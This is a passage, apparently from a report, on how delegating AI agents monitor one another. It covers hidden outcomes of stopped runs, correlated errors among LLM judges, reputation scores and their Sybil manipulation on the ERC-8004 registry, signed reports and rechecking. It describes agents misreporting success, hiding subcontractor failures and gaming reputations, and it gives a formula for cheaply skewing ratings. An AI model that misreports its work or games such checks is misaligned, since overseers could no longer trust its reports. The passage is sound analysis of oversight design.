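When A stops B at minute 25, it never learns whether B would have recovered by minute 60. Suppose A stops 20 of 100 jobs, and 76 of the other 80 succeed. B's success rate is 95% if A leaves out the stopped jobs and 76% if A counts them as failures. If B would have recovered in all 20, the rate would have been 96% without the stops, and A can't tell from the record alone where between 76% and 96% it would have fallen.

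Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that it arises when an earlier human decision determines which outcomes are observed, so the observed cases are not a random sample. Payment companies have the same problem. According to a PyData talk abstract, when Stripe blocks a payment as fraudulent, it can't observe whether it really was.

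Evidence suggests that interrupted runs would often have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a monitor that predicted failure and then either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On held-out tasks, the monitor distinguished failing runs from successful ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. Yet on one benchmark, its interventions cut the success rate of an agent built on the MiniMax-M2.1 model from 64% to 38.5% at best. In a pilot with 50 household tasks, another agent failed about 56% of the runs it would have completed without the monitor. That percentage is based on few runs, because the agent completed only about one task in nine without the monitor.

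So A should not assume that a stopped run was a failure, and it can't safely ask a language model to decide either. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed coding runs, and mixed in ten successful runs. The newest two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each marked a "mistake" in eight of the ten successful runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator, who worked from plain pages under the same rubric, flagged zero and one of them, respectively. Ten runs are too few to rank the models, but some of the strongest judges of 2026 evidently mark mistakes that an agent later recovers from.

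Acting on a prediction can also distort the predictor's record. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng and colleagues (2023) study an algorithm that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. If doctors give a flagged patient extra care and the patient stays well, a simple count of false alarms will include that useful warning. In simulations, they compared six ways of monitoring such an algorithm and found that the choice affected the results. A's count of false alarms has the same weakness.

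### Recovering the missing results

To reduce masking, A can save B's work before reviewers change it. This requires storage and grading both the uncorrected and final versions, and the extra copy of the retailer's data could leak. A can instead log every repair, which takes less work, and subtract the rescued jobs from the successful ones. If 90% of jobs end well and reviewers rescued 30% of all jobs, B succeeded unaided in 60%. This figure will be wrong if reviewers leave some fixes out of the log or record cosmetic changes as rescues.

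Azevedo warns that the corrected and uncorrected records can also contaminate each other. Suppose a reviewer fixes the price format in B's first batch, and B copies the fix in the other nine. Those nine batches no longer show what B can do without help, even if A saves each one before review.

For a stopped run, A can rebuild the state in a test environment and let B continue from there several times. Shen and colleagues did this with coding agents. They define the value of a run after *t* steps as

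V(h_t) = P(success | everything that has happened up to step t, and the remaining budget)

and estimate it by the share of continuations that succeed. They managed to reconstruct 70 of the 94 runs they tried (74%). The others printed values that changed from one replay to the next, so the researchers could not confirm that they had restored the same state. If such runs are also unusually hard, leaving them out would bias A's estimate again.

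Tracing how a run's chance of success changed from step to step took 331 continuations on average, about 55 of which only tested the judges. A needs to know B's chance of success only at the moment it stopped B. Shen and colleagues used up to 24 continuations at a single point in a run to establish that the chance of success had fallen below 15%. Because the database job had 35 minutes left, 24 continuations would take up to 14 hours of B's computing time, though they could run in parallel. B's owner would also have to supply B's message history, and the test database would not contain the live shop's customers.

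Replay can also show whether a correction helped. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares runs continued from a corrected action with runs continued from the agent's original action. Without the second group, A would credit the correction with recoveries that B would have made anyway. Such experiments are rare. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) used two language models to classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

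The most direct method is to let some jobs run without intervention. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about Stripe, Manapat describes adding randomness to a live system so that the company can evaluate its models fairly. A could do the same with low-risk jobs, such as transfers into a shop that hasn't opened yet. When the monitor would stop one of these jobs, A lets it continue with a probability of one in ten and records that probability.

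If the monitor raises 200 such alarms a year, 20 jobs continue. Suppose eight of them succeed and 12 fail, and each failure costs $50 to redo. A has paid $600 to learn that about 40% of the stopped jobs would have recovered, though with only 20 jobs the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. A more precise estimate would require more failures. A also has to repeat the test from time to time because B and its jobs change. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests repeating such tests for systems whose interventions may change outcomes.

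The result applies only to jobs that A was willing to let B do without intervention. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same gap in human decisions. If people always screen out a certain kind of case, its outcome never enters the data, and a model can only extrapolate. A can't let B delete a live catalogue to find out whether B would have stopped by itself, so A has to rely on replay for jobs like that.

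## Turning records into reputations

After a few hundred jobs, A may have a fair idea of how well B moves catalogues. Another shop looking for an agent doesn't have A's data unless A shares it. Reputation is a record of past conduct that others can see and use to predict future conduct. It differs from performance data, which A can keep to itself, and from trust, which is one delegator's belief that B will do a particular task as agreed.

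Two delegators can read the same reputation and decide differently. Suppose B has a public record of 95 successes in 100 catalogue moves. A shoe shop might hire B on that basis. A pharmacy that keeps prescriptions in the same database as its catalogue might not, because none of those jobs involved data that sensitive. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching the trust in a delegatee to its real abilities. A public score can help the pharmacy do this, but the pharmacy still has to decide what the score means for its own task.

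A delegator doesn't always need reputation. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, it can do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, or go back to an agent it already trusts. Reputation matters most when the delegator doesn't know any of the candidates.

### Informing strangers and deterring bad work

A reputation informs other delegators and also gives B's owner something to lose. The retailer may not change databases again for years, so it can't reward B with more work, but other shops can. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists reputation alongside contracts as a device for making commitments.

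Publishing breaches can greatly reduce how much monitoring A needs. In the earlier example, with a $40 gain from a breach, an 80% detection rate and a $200 penalty, A had to check 25% of jobs. Suppose B's owner would also lose ten later jobs, each with a profit of $30, if a breach were published. The total loss is then $500, and A has to check only $40 ÷ (0.8 × $500), or 10%, of jobs.

Reputation can inform others without deterring bad behavior. Like a penalty, it does little to prevent honest mistakes, although other shops can still use a bad record as a warning. And if B's owner plans to close the business next week, even a perfectly accurate record gives it no reason to behave well until then.

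### The beta reputation score

The simplest way to turn a record into a score is to divide successes by jobs. But then an agent with one successful job would score 100%, above an agent with 990 successes in 1,000. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that takes account of how little a short record proves. With *r* successes and *s* failures,

score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

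The formula starts with every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each result then updates this probability distribution, called a beta distribution, and the score is the distribution's average. The score is also the probability that the next job will succeed, if that job resembles the earlier ones.

| Record | Score | Likely range of the true success rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.50 | 3% to 98% |
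| 1 success | 0.67 | 16% to 99% |
| 18 successes, 2 failures | (18 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 0.86 | 70% to 97% |
| 180 successes, 20 failures | 0.90 | 85% to 93% |

An agent that has completed 20 jobs and one that has completed 200 can have the same success rate and similar scores, although the longer record is much stronger evidence. A marketplace should therefore publish the number of jobs along with the score.

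Even together, the two numbers leave out most of what a performance record contains. B's two failures might both be catalogues that arrived six minutes late, or one might be a deleted database. The 18 successes might come from an older model, or from jobs that reviewers repaired before anyone recorded the result. Jøsang and Ismail allowed for some of this by giving old feedback less weight and discounting feedback from sources with a poor reputation. The formula includes no check on whether a reported success was real, so false successes raise the score as much as true ones.

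The score also does not reflect how hard the jobs were. Suppose B succeeds in 98% of simple transfers and 60% of difficult ones, while a rival succeeds in 75% of the difficult ones. If B accepts 100 simple jobs and the rival 100 difficult ones, they will typically end up with scores of 0.97 and 0.75. A shop with a difficult catalogue would then choose B, the worse agent for the job. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only easy tasks. Separate scores for each level of difficulty would help, but someone other than B would have to assign the levels, because B could label its simple jobs as difficult.

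### Ledgers, credentials and behavioural scores

Tomašev and colleagues describe three models for building reputations. One is a ledger of results that nobody can alter. The entry for the retailer's job would show whether all the records arrived, what resources B used and whether it kept to its limits. Because the ledger can't be altered, B can't delete records of its failures, but any false entries also remain. If A recorded a success before it discovered that the prices were in cents, it would have to add a correction, and other shops would have to read both entries.

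In another model, agents and firms issue signed credentials. The retailer could sign a statement that B moved 10,000 records without reading the customer tables, and B could show this to its next client. That client can check who signed the statement but still has to decide how much to trust the retailer. B also chooses which credentials to show. It could present 20 favorable ones after doing 20 jobs or 200, so the client would need some way to find out about any jobs B left out.

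Behavioural scores rate how an agent works, for example how clearly it explains its decisions and how consistently it follows safety rules. Unlike a ledger of results, they could show that B broke the rules to deliver a perfect catalogue. But they require process-level monitoring, and a score for clear explanations may reward an agent for writing merely convincing ones.

All three depend on somebody having watched the work. They also depend on B keeping the same name.

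### When a new name is cheap

An agent with two successes and 18 failures has a beta score of 3 ÷ 22, or 0.14. If its owner closes the account and registers the agent under a new name, the score rises to 0.50.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, strangers meet repeatedly and anyone can freely take a new name. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers poorly until the newcomers build a record, which the paper calls paying their dues. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have taken new names.

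An entry fee would let people trust newcomers sooner, but it would exclude those who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick also considered free identifiers that each person can obtain only once. For AI agents, such an identifier would have to belong to the company behind the agent, since the company can run any number of copies.

### Keeping a reputation or cashing it in

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines the owner's choice in more detail. It separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it. Both bring in business, but more business also means more value to steal, so a good reputation makes both honesty and cheating more profitable.

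In each period, clients entrust the agent with work worth *v*. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of it. A dishonest one keeps a share *θ* of that value, for example by taking money in advance and disappearing, and then has to rebuild from a bad or empty record. Income one period later counts for *β* times as much as income now. If reputation changes slowly and the cost of doing good work is left aside, the owner compares

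honesty: f × v ÷ (1 − β)

cheating: θ × v − the fixed cost of starting again + the value of the new identity

To put numbers on this, take the fee of 6% and stealable share of 70% from the paper's simulations. Suppose that starting again costs B's owner $1,500 and that the new identity earns nothing:

| Value entrusted each month | β | Staying honest is worth | Cheating is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
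| $10,000 | 0.90 | $6,000 | $5,500 |
| $20,000 | 0.90 | $12,000 | $12,500 |
| $10,000 | 0.95 | $12,000 | $5,500 |
| $20,000 | 0.95 | $24,000 | $12,500 |

When *β* is 0.90, B stays honest while it is small and cheats once its reputation has doubled its business. In this simplified case, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

θ > f ÷ (1 − β)

Here 0.70 is more than 0.60, so a better reputation eventually makes B less reliable. When *β* is 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.20, and a better reputation gives B more reason to be honest. Gatta and colleagues link *β* to how often clients arrive, so agents should be more honest in a busy market than in a slow one.

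The value of a new identity can reverse these results. In the third row, honesty is worth $6,500 more than cheating. If B could win back all its clients immediately under another name, the new identity would be worth $11,400, and cheating would be more profitable. In the model, an agent may also lose less by keeping its old name after misconduct, if clients still give it credit for a long history. A market can therefore weaken deterrence by letting old successes reduce the effect of a proven fraud on an agent's reputation, as the beta formula does.

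Suppose B has to deposit 10% of the value entrusted to it, or $2,000 in the second row, and forfeits the deposit if it cheats. Cheating is then worth $10,500. Tying up the money also has a cost, because B's owner could have used it elsewhere. At 3% a month, that is $60, or $600 over the life of the business, which reduces the value of honesty to $11,400. The deposit is enough to keep B honest, but it makes honest work 5% less profitable.

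If tying up money were expensive enough, a larger deposit would cost an honest agent more than a dishonest one. Gatta and colleagues show that this can increase the temptation to cheat at a given level of business. In the limiting case where reputation does not change with each job, a larger deposit still can't make an honest agent cheat if the cost of tying up money stays within the limits they assume. They leave larger deposits for later work.

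Deposits also make extra business less profitable, so even an honest agent has less reason to improve its reputation by doing better work. Gatta and colleagues prove that the agent's best level of effort never rises with the deposit and may fall. They recommend a deposit just large enough to prevent cheating, and suggest paying interest on it to reduce the burden.

This theoretical model makes monitoring look easier than it is, because it assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation and costs it the deposit, and that nobody submits fake ratings. If a monitor caught B only half the time, a $2,000 deposit would deter it about as much as a certain loss of $1,000.

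### Ratings without monitoring in the ERC-8004 registry

The ERC-8004 registry shows what can happen when identities are cheap to create and ratings need no evidence. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for finding and assessing unfamiliar AI agents. It runs on blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can add to for a small fee and that no single party can rewrite. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains.

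The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a token that points to a description of its services. The owner can sell this token, so a good record could pass to a buyer who did none of the work. The Reputation Registry stores each piece of client feedback as a number, with labels for what the number measures. The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

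Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the identity and feedback records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of them, so the part of the system closest to monitoring was missing. The other two registries had grown quickly:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
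| Agents with a valid description and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of a feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Feedback with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
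| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents appear to be placeholders. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no description at all.

The figures on evidence matter most for monitoring. Reviewers can attach proof of a payment or a link to a task, but the registry neither requires nor checks this evidence, and almost no reviewers attached any. On Base, where Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment records, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent any agent a payment of the type that agents commonly use there.

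A reviewer who attaches no proof may still have dealt with the agent. A program can test, without paying an agent, whether it responds to messages, and many of the Ethereum ratings have labels for this kind of test. But a shop reading the registry can't distinguish such a test from an invented number, so for its purposes these ratings have no monitoring behind them. Attached proof was no better a guide, since Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the Base ratings with a claimed payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

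The only rule against self-promotion stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it. An owner can get around this by opening another account. When one party runs several accounts while pretending to be different parties, the accounts are called Sybil identities. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange could also have one. The percentages therefore describe suspected Sybil identities.

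Some groups of accounts behaved in ways that strengthen the suspicion. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain. In 73% of those ratings, the score was exactly 70.

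Removing the flagged feedback often left agents with no score. Where other ratings remained, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, which suggests that the flagged accounts had been inflating scores there. But it rose by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed on Base, so some flagged accounts may have been generating activity for reasons other than making agents look better.

Manipulating a score takes very little money. The registry can calculate a simple average, but it sets no practical limit on the numbers that reviewers enter. To move an average from *m* to a target *τ* after *n* ratings, one reviewer needs to submit

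(n + 1) × τ − n × m

If B had 20 ratings with an average of 86, a single rating of −1,720 would reduce its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but eight ratings of 100 would still raise B's average to 90, at a total cost of about two cents on Base. The typical agent in the study needed only one such rating to reach 90.

Even honest ratings are hard to compare. Reviewers use the same field for scores out of five, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so a "4" could be an excellent review or a terrible one. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores had almost no correlation (0.05).

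ERC-8004 leaves filtering and scoring to other services by design, and its specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. Xiong and colleagues object that those services still depend on the same unsupported feedback. They want the registry to require that feedback link to a real payment or task, put each kind of rating on a fixed scale, and limit the influence of accounts that share a funder. They have not tested these changes.

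The market was also tiny. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total. When jobs cost $200, clients may review more carefully and attackers may put more care into fakes. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agents had registered in blockchain markets by October 2026. Growth in registrations alone would not show that the market had matured, because anyone can still register an agent that does nothing.

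### Ratings from payment histories

Ratings can instead be based on whom clients pay, ignoring what they say. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, built ratings from 66 million payments through x402, a system that lets software pay for a web service as part of its request. Over 157 days, from March to August 2026, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers a total of $6.1 million. The median payment was one cent.

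Counting customers would fail for the same reason as counting reviews, because B's owner could create a thousand buyers and have them pay B, losing only the transaction fees. Anduin therefore starts from providers that the buyer already uses. It finds other buyers that pay those providers, then looks at where else those buyers spend money.

Suppose A has paid an image-hosting service $50. A bookshop has paid the same service $30 and has paid B $200. The connection from A to B is only as strong as its weakest payment:

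min($50, $30, $200) = $30

If B's owner sets up a fake bookshop that pays B $10,000 but has paid the image host only $1, the connection is worth $1. To strengthen it, the owner has to send real money to a business it doesn't control. In the strictest version of the rating, B's total from all connections can never exceed what A has paid to providers it knows, however many fake buyers B's owner creates.

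That version often gives several providers the same top score, so Ramji and colleagues also developed looser versions. They tested these on 813 buyers by hiding later payments and predicting which new provider each buyer would pay next. The best version ranked the right provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. In simulated attacks, manipulating this rating cost 20% of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for a standard recommendation method that counts customers in common.

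These results are promising, although the simulation could overestimate the cost in some cases. It treats money paid to an honest provider as lost, but if B's owner needs image hosting anyway, the payment buys something useful. The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses. And it can't rate a provider until other customers connect it to the buyer, so honest newcomers again have to wait.

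Ramji and colleagues argue that voluntary ratings are too rare to be useful, and put their number at under 4,000. Xiong and colleagues found about as many on Ethereum alone, but another 152,000 on the other two blockchains. Those markets are short of ratings backed by evidence.

### What a payment proves

A payment proves that money changed hands, which most ERC-8004 feedback does not, but it is weaker evidence that the work was good. In x402, the buyer authorises payment before it receives the service, so a first payment shows only that the buyer expected something useful. Repeated payments are more informative, since a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. But a buyer may keep paying because switching is inconvenient or because it hasn't noticed a problem.

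In the database job, A would have paid B the $200 at minute 48, before anyone discovered that the prices were in cents. A payment-based rating would count that payment in B's favor. If A's checks never revealed the fault, A might hire B again and raise the rating. Payment histories therefore contain the same false successes as the monitoring that led to the payments.

Anduin's test doesn't address this problem, because predicting whom a buyer will pay next is different from predicting who will do good work. If buyers follow each other to a popular but careless provider, a rating that predicts their choices will score well. To test whether the ratings reflect quality, someone would have to compare them with checked results from a sample of jobs.

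Payments would be stronger evidence of good work if clients released them only after a check. ERC-8183, another proposed standard, holds the client's money until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. Ramji and colleagues consider this impractical for their market, where the minimum charge of about $1 would be about 100 times a one-cent payment. For a $200 job, the same charge would be 0.5% of the price. The evaluator could still be wrong, but the payment would at least show that somebody had looked at the work.

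### Limiting the loss when a reputation is wrong

Since any score can mislead, Zhang and colleagues propose limiting how much clients can lose by relying on one. Their system, AgentValve, represents trust as a network of links, each with a capacity in dollars. A can pay B $200 only if the paths from A to B have at least $200 of unused capacity. The payment reserves that capacity until A gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback releases it, and negative feedback removes it permanently.

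If only two links run from honest agents to a group of cheats, each with a capacity of $10, then honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any time. The cheats can create 10,000 more identities and trust each other with millions of dollars, but every payment from an honest agent to the group still has to pass through one of those two links.

Dishonest clients could also destroy honest agents' capacity by complaining about good work. AgentValve limits this damage by making them pay honest providers first and by restricting the length of paths. If paths have at most four links, dishonest clients who pay honest providers a total of $100 can destroy at most $300 of capacity between honest agents.

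Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on artificial workloads. The limits held against up to 10,000 Sybil identities. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is negligible for B's job but several times the median x402 payment. Someone also has to choose the trusted accounts that the network starts from.

The limit covers only the payment, not the damage an agent can do with its access. A could cap its exposure to B at $200 and still lose a catalogue worth far more. The limit also depends on clients noticing bad work. If A gives positive feedback on the transfer before it notices that the prices are in cents, AgentValve releases the $200 of capacity, and the next shop can lose the same amount to B.

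## Who does the monitoring and whose reports can be trusted

A delegator can get evidence from the delegatee, its own checks, a third party, or the system where the work takes place. In the database job, these are B's report, the comparison A runs, an outside auditor, and the database's log of every request.

| Source | What it can cover | Cost to A | Likely bias | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
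| B's logs and reports | Everything B does, including its plans and its dealings with C | Very low | B's owner earns $200 if the job looks successful | Weak when they support B, strong when they admit a fault |
| A's own checks | The results, and any system that A can enter | Computing time or a specialist's time | The retailer may save $200 by finding a breach | B can object unless someone else can repeat the check |
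| A third party | Whatever A and B let it see | A fee | It may favour whoever chose it and pays it | Strong if both sides accepted it beforehand |
| The system where the work takes place | Requests that reached it, but not the reasons for them | Low if it already keeps a log | Little, unless it belongs to one of the parties | Strong if nobody could have edited the log |

B's own records cover the most, but agents often report success on tasks they have failed, so A needs an independent source to check those records against. However, according to *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), every commercial product for observing agents collects its data on the agent's side, either inside the agent's software or from its operator's servers. An attacker who takes over B would also control the code that writes the log.

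Figuera would have the receiving service keep the record instead. When B queries the database, the database signs a receipt and encrypts it for the person or firm the agent acts for. It then publishes the receipt in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The receipt gives the time, the type of request and whether it succeeded. It includes the data only as hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes.

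This would stop B from hiding a query to a customer table, but it would not help if B never tried to move the last 300 records, because a request that B never sends leaves no receipt. In this job the retailer also owns the database, so it could sign a false receipt at the start, although it could not rewrite one later. Figuera concedes that services may collude with an agent's operator and that, for now, they have no reason to issue receipts.

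### When A cannot see C

A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C. B may also want to keep the name of its supplier, C, from its customer, A. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can control every agent in a system it governs alone, but not in one where its agents work with other organisations' agents.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that B monitor C and report to A. B's report might state that C finished the images, scored 0.87 for quality and used five hours of computing time. B signs the report and attaches C's signed statement. A then has to check both B's work on the records and B's monitoring of C. Since A may be unable to inspect that monitoring, the paper proposes that a trusted outside body certify it. Liability follows the contracts, so if C's mistakes cost the retailer money, A claims from B, and B claims from C.

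B's software signs a report by computing a hash of the text and combining it with a secret key. Anyone with B's matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The signature does not show that the text is true or complete, since B could sign "C finished all the images" without opening any of them.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents' outputs. It treats a signature as evidence of what an agent produced and who delegated the work, but not as evidence that the output was harmless. It also considers a thief who steals one agent's key and claims that another agent hired the first. Of the three schemes the paper compares, only the one that also requires the hiring agent's signature rejects this claim.

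Signatures are still useful when B's report turns out to be false, because B will find it hard to deny having made it. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, call this non-repudiation. They add that a record's value as evidence also depends on how an organisation produces, protects and keeps it. If A, B and C each keep their own records and C deletes its copy after a week, an arbitrator may be unable to work out who asked for what.

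### Rechecking B's reports

Suppose C processes 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong. B reports 70 failures and counts the other 30 as successes, so its signed report lists 930 successes. A can't afford to open every image, so it picks 50 of the 930 at random and checks them itself. The chance that it finds at least one false report is

1 − (900/930 × 899/929 × … × 851/881) ≈ 0.81

Each fraction is the chance that the next image is a real success, given that all the earlier ones were. Larger samples catch more, but a few false reports can easily escape:

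| Images that A rechecks | Chance of finding a false report if there are 30 | Chance if there are 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 5% |
| 50 | 81% | 25% |
| 100 | 97% | 44% |

The calculation assumes that A recognises every wrong image in its sample. If A recognises only 80% of them, the 81% falls to about 74%. A also has to choose the sample after B has signed the report, because otherwise B could repair only those 50 images.

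The recheck is more useful for detecting that B's report is unreliable than for measuring how unreliable it is. Suppose A finds two false reports among the 50 it rechecks. That 4% rate suggests about 37 false reports among the 930 and 107 failures in total, close to the true 100. But because the sample is so small, the number of false reports among the 930 could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 130.

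Two false reports don't prove that B lied, because B may have looked at the images and missed the mistakes, or copied C's figures without looking. The difference hardly matters when A is deciding whether to rely on B's next report. A should also recheck a few of the 70 reported failures, because B might call good work a failure to avoid paying C.

Tomašev and colleagues describe contracts that treat a task as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and deposits money to back the challenge. Under such a contract, A has to finish its rechecks before that period ends. Problems found later could still damage B's reputation, but A might not recover any of the payment.

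Longer chains lose more information. Here B reports 70% of C's failures to A. If B learned about C through another agent that also reported 70%, A would hear of 49 failures in 100.

### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

Rechecks can uncover false reports, and a monitor that expects a recheck has a reason to be honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with human auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

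The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the rechecks earned more.

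Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The same audit firms reported differently depending on which rules applied to a plant, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

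Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors put 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread in readings between plants. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues found no significant rise in the share of readings within the limit. They attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to clean up. The estimate is also affected by a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

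The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the engineers might collude with auditors if the scheme ran for longer than two years.

### What carries over to agents

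B is in a similar position to an auditor under the old rules, because it chose C and may lose its own fee if it reports that C failed. A marketplace could copy the experiment by collecting a small charge on every job, picking a monitor at random and paying it the same amount whatever it finds. However, a marketplace that earns a commission only on successful jobs may prefer lenient monitors.

Rechecks should work better for digital work than they did for factories. The typical recheck in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, by which time a plant's emissions could have changed. With digital work, A can open the same file that B approved, if someone kept it.

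Under the old rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. A should be similarly suspicious of a monitoring service that charges less than the cost of the computing time needed to read B's records.

The incentives may carry over less well to AI monitors. The auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure pollution, and the new rules gave them a reason to do it. If a language model can't tell a wrong product picture from a right one, offering its owner a bonus won't improve the model. The owner might buy a better one, but that takes longer than telling an auditor to take the sample. The threat of exclusion is also weaker if the owner can register the monitor again under a new name.

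Accuracy pay also depends on an independent recheck. In Gujarat, an auditor earned more when its readings matched those of the engineers, who took their own samples. If the monitor and the rechecker are both language models with the same weaknesses, the bonus rewards the monitor for repeating the rechecker's mistakes.

### Two monitors that make the same mistakes

Two monitors are independent if a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. If each misjudges a share *e* of jobs, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both are wrong on a share

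e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

If two independent monitors each had an error rate of 8%, both would be wrong on 0.6% of jobs. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on 4.8%, so the second monitor would catch fewer than half of the first one's errors.

That correlation comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked language models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In a larger group of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, the average correlation was 0.21. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

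10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

So if all ten agree that C's images are correct, A has far less evidence than it would from ten independent opinions. The figures may differ for monitors that inspect an agent's work, since these judges only compared pairs of answers.

Using a second monitor from another company may not help much. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three Google models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and specialised decision models, though it tested only two decision models.

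Pairing a strong model with a weaker one gives more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and the smaller ones, which were right about 66% of the time. If A paired a monitor that errs on 8% of jobs with one that errs on 34%, both would be wrong on about 3.6%. But they would disagree on about 35% of jobs, compared with 6% for the two strong monitors. Somebody would have to settle those cases.

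Shared errors also weaken one of the verification methods that Tomašev and colleagues list, in which several agents judge a result and those that give the majority answer share a reward. The method works if the truth is the easiest answer for the agents to agree on. But if most of them run on similar models and miss the same fault, an agent that reports the fault loses its share of the reward.

A can make two monitors more independent by giving them different evidence as well as using different models. If both read B's log, they will both miss whatever B left out, even if the models are different. One could read B's log while the other reads receipts from the database. For some terms, A doesn't need a second model, because a short program can compare the records row by row.

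### Proving a property without showing the data

Rechecking requires access, which B may refuse in order to protect its conversion method or another customer's personal data. B can instead disclose less and try to prove what A needs to know.

The simplest option is a summary report of 930 successes and 70 failures, with no files attached. It reveals almost nothing, but A has to trust B's numbers. B can make the summary checkable by combining the hashes of all 1,000 results into a single hash and signing it before A picks its 50 images. B then reveals only those images, each with about ten further hashes that show it belonged to the original set. A still has an 81% chance of finding a false report, but sees 50 images instead of 1,000.

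Zero-knowledge proofs can reveal less still. A and B first write the property as a precise calculation, *P*. B then runs the calculation on its private data *w* and produces a short proof of this statement:
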